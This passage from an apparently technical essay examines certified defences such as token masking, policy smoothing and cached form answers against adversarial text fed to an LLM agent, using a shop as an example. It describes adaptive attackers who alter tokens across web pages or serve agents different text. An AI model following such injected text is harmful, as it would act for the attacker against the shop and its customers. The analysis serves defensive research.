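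The shop can extend the proof by drawing fresh masks for each text after it arrives. The side-by-side argument for masking then carries over to an honest and an attacked conversation. As long as the masks have hidden every changed token, the agent has done exactly the same in both, so the attacker has learned nothing extra to adapt to. If the attacker changes d₁ tokens in one text and d₂ in the next, the masks hide them all with probability β^(d₁ + d₂), even if the attacker chose the second set after seeing how the agent reacted to the first. With at most D changed tokens in the whole conversation, the probability of the desired answer is therefore at least

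p_A − (1 − β^D).

Policy smoothing, a method from reinforcement learning, has a similar structure. An agent there acts on a stream of numerical observations. The defender adds fresh Gaussian noise to each one, and the guarantee covers an attacker who adapts but whose changes have a limited total size over the whole run. To carry this over to a reasoning model, the shop would need:

- a limit on changes to all incoming texts together, because a limit per text grows with the number of texts
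- new noise for every text, which the attacker can't see before writing
- an agent that never reads the unmasked versions, even through a later tool call
- an estimate of p_A from complete honest runs, including the questions and replies

These conditions are hard to meet. If an agent reads 50 web pages with two changed tokens on each, the total number of changed tokens is D = 100, and a majority certificate would require masking more than 99% of every page. The shop also can't hold the same conversation with a customer 459 times to estimate p_A. It could read a web page that many times, though a dishonest site may recognise the agent and serve it different text on each visit. If the attacker writes whole pages, counting changed tokens is useless, and separate chains for each document are more suitable.

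Lecuyer's *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* describes certificates for multi-step defences in which the model adapts at test time. These are useful for certifying an agent, but an agent also needs a proof that covers inputs that depend on its own earlier steps.

### Fixed templates and short fields

Supporters of narrow certificates can reply that many systems read little free text. The shop could replace the email with a form with a fixed template and a few fields. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* divides the prompt this way, keeping the template visible and masking only the part the user controls. Its threat model mentions insertions and deletions, but the distance in its proof counts only replacements. That mismatch doesn't matter in a field of fixed length, such as an eight-digit order number.

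But a certificate for a short field isn't useful if the customer controls the whole field. Suppose the form has room for a ten-token comment, and the shop certifies its answer against ten replaced tokens. Then nothing the customer writes there can change the answer, so the shop could remove the field. Certificates for a few changed tokens make more sense for text that someone trustworthy wrote and an attacker can alter only slightly, such as a scanned receipt with one or two forged words. Even then, the shop should leave fields like the price out of the certificate, because changing one digit there should change the answer.

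The shop doesn't need smoothing if there are few enough ways to fill in the form. With eight reasons for a return, three conditions of the item and 0 to 60 days since purchase, there are 1,464 possible forms. The shop can run 11 chains on each and store the majority answer. This costs about $80 at 5,000 tokens per chain and $1 per million tokens. The shop then looks up the stored answer for each request, so clever wording and repeated attempts can't change it. A person can also check all 1,464 answers and correct the wrong ones.
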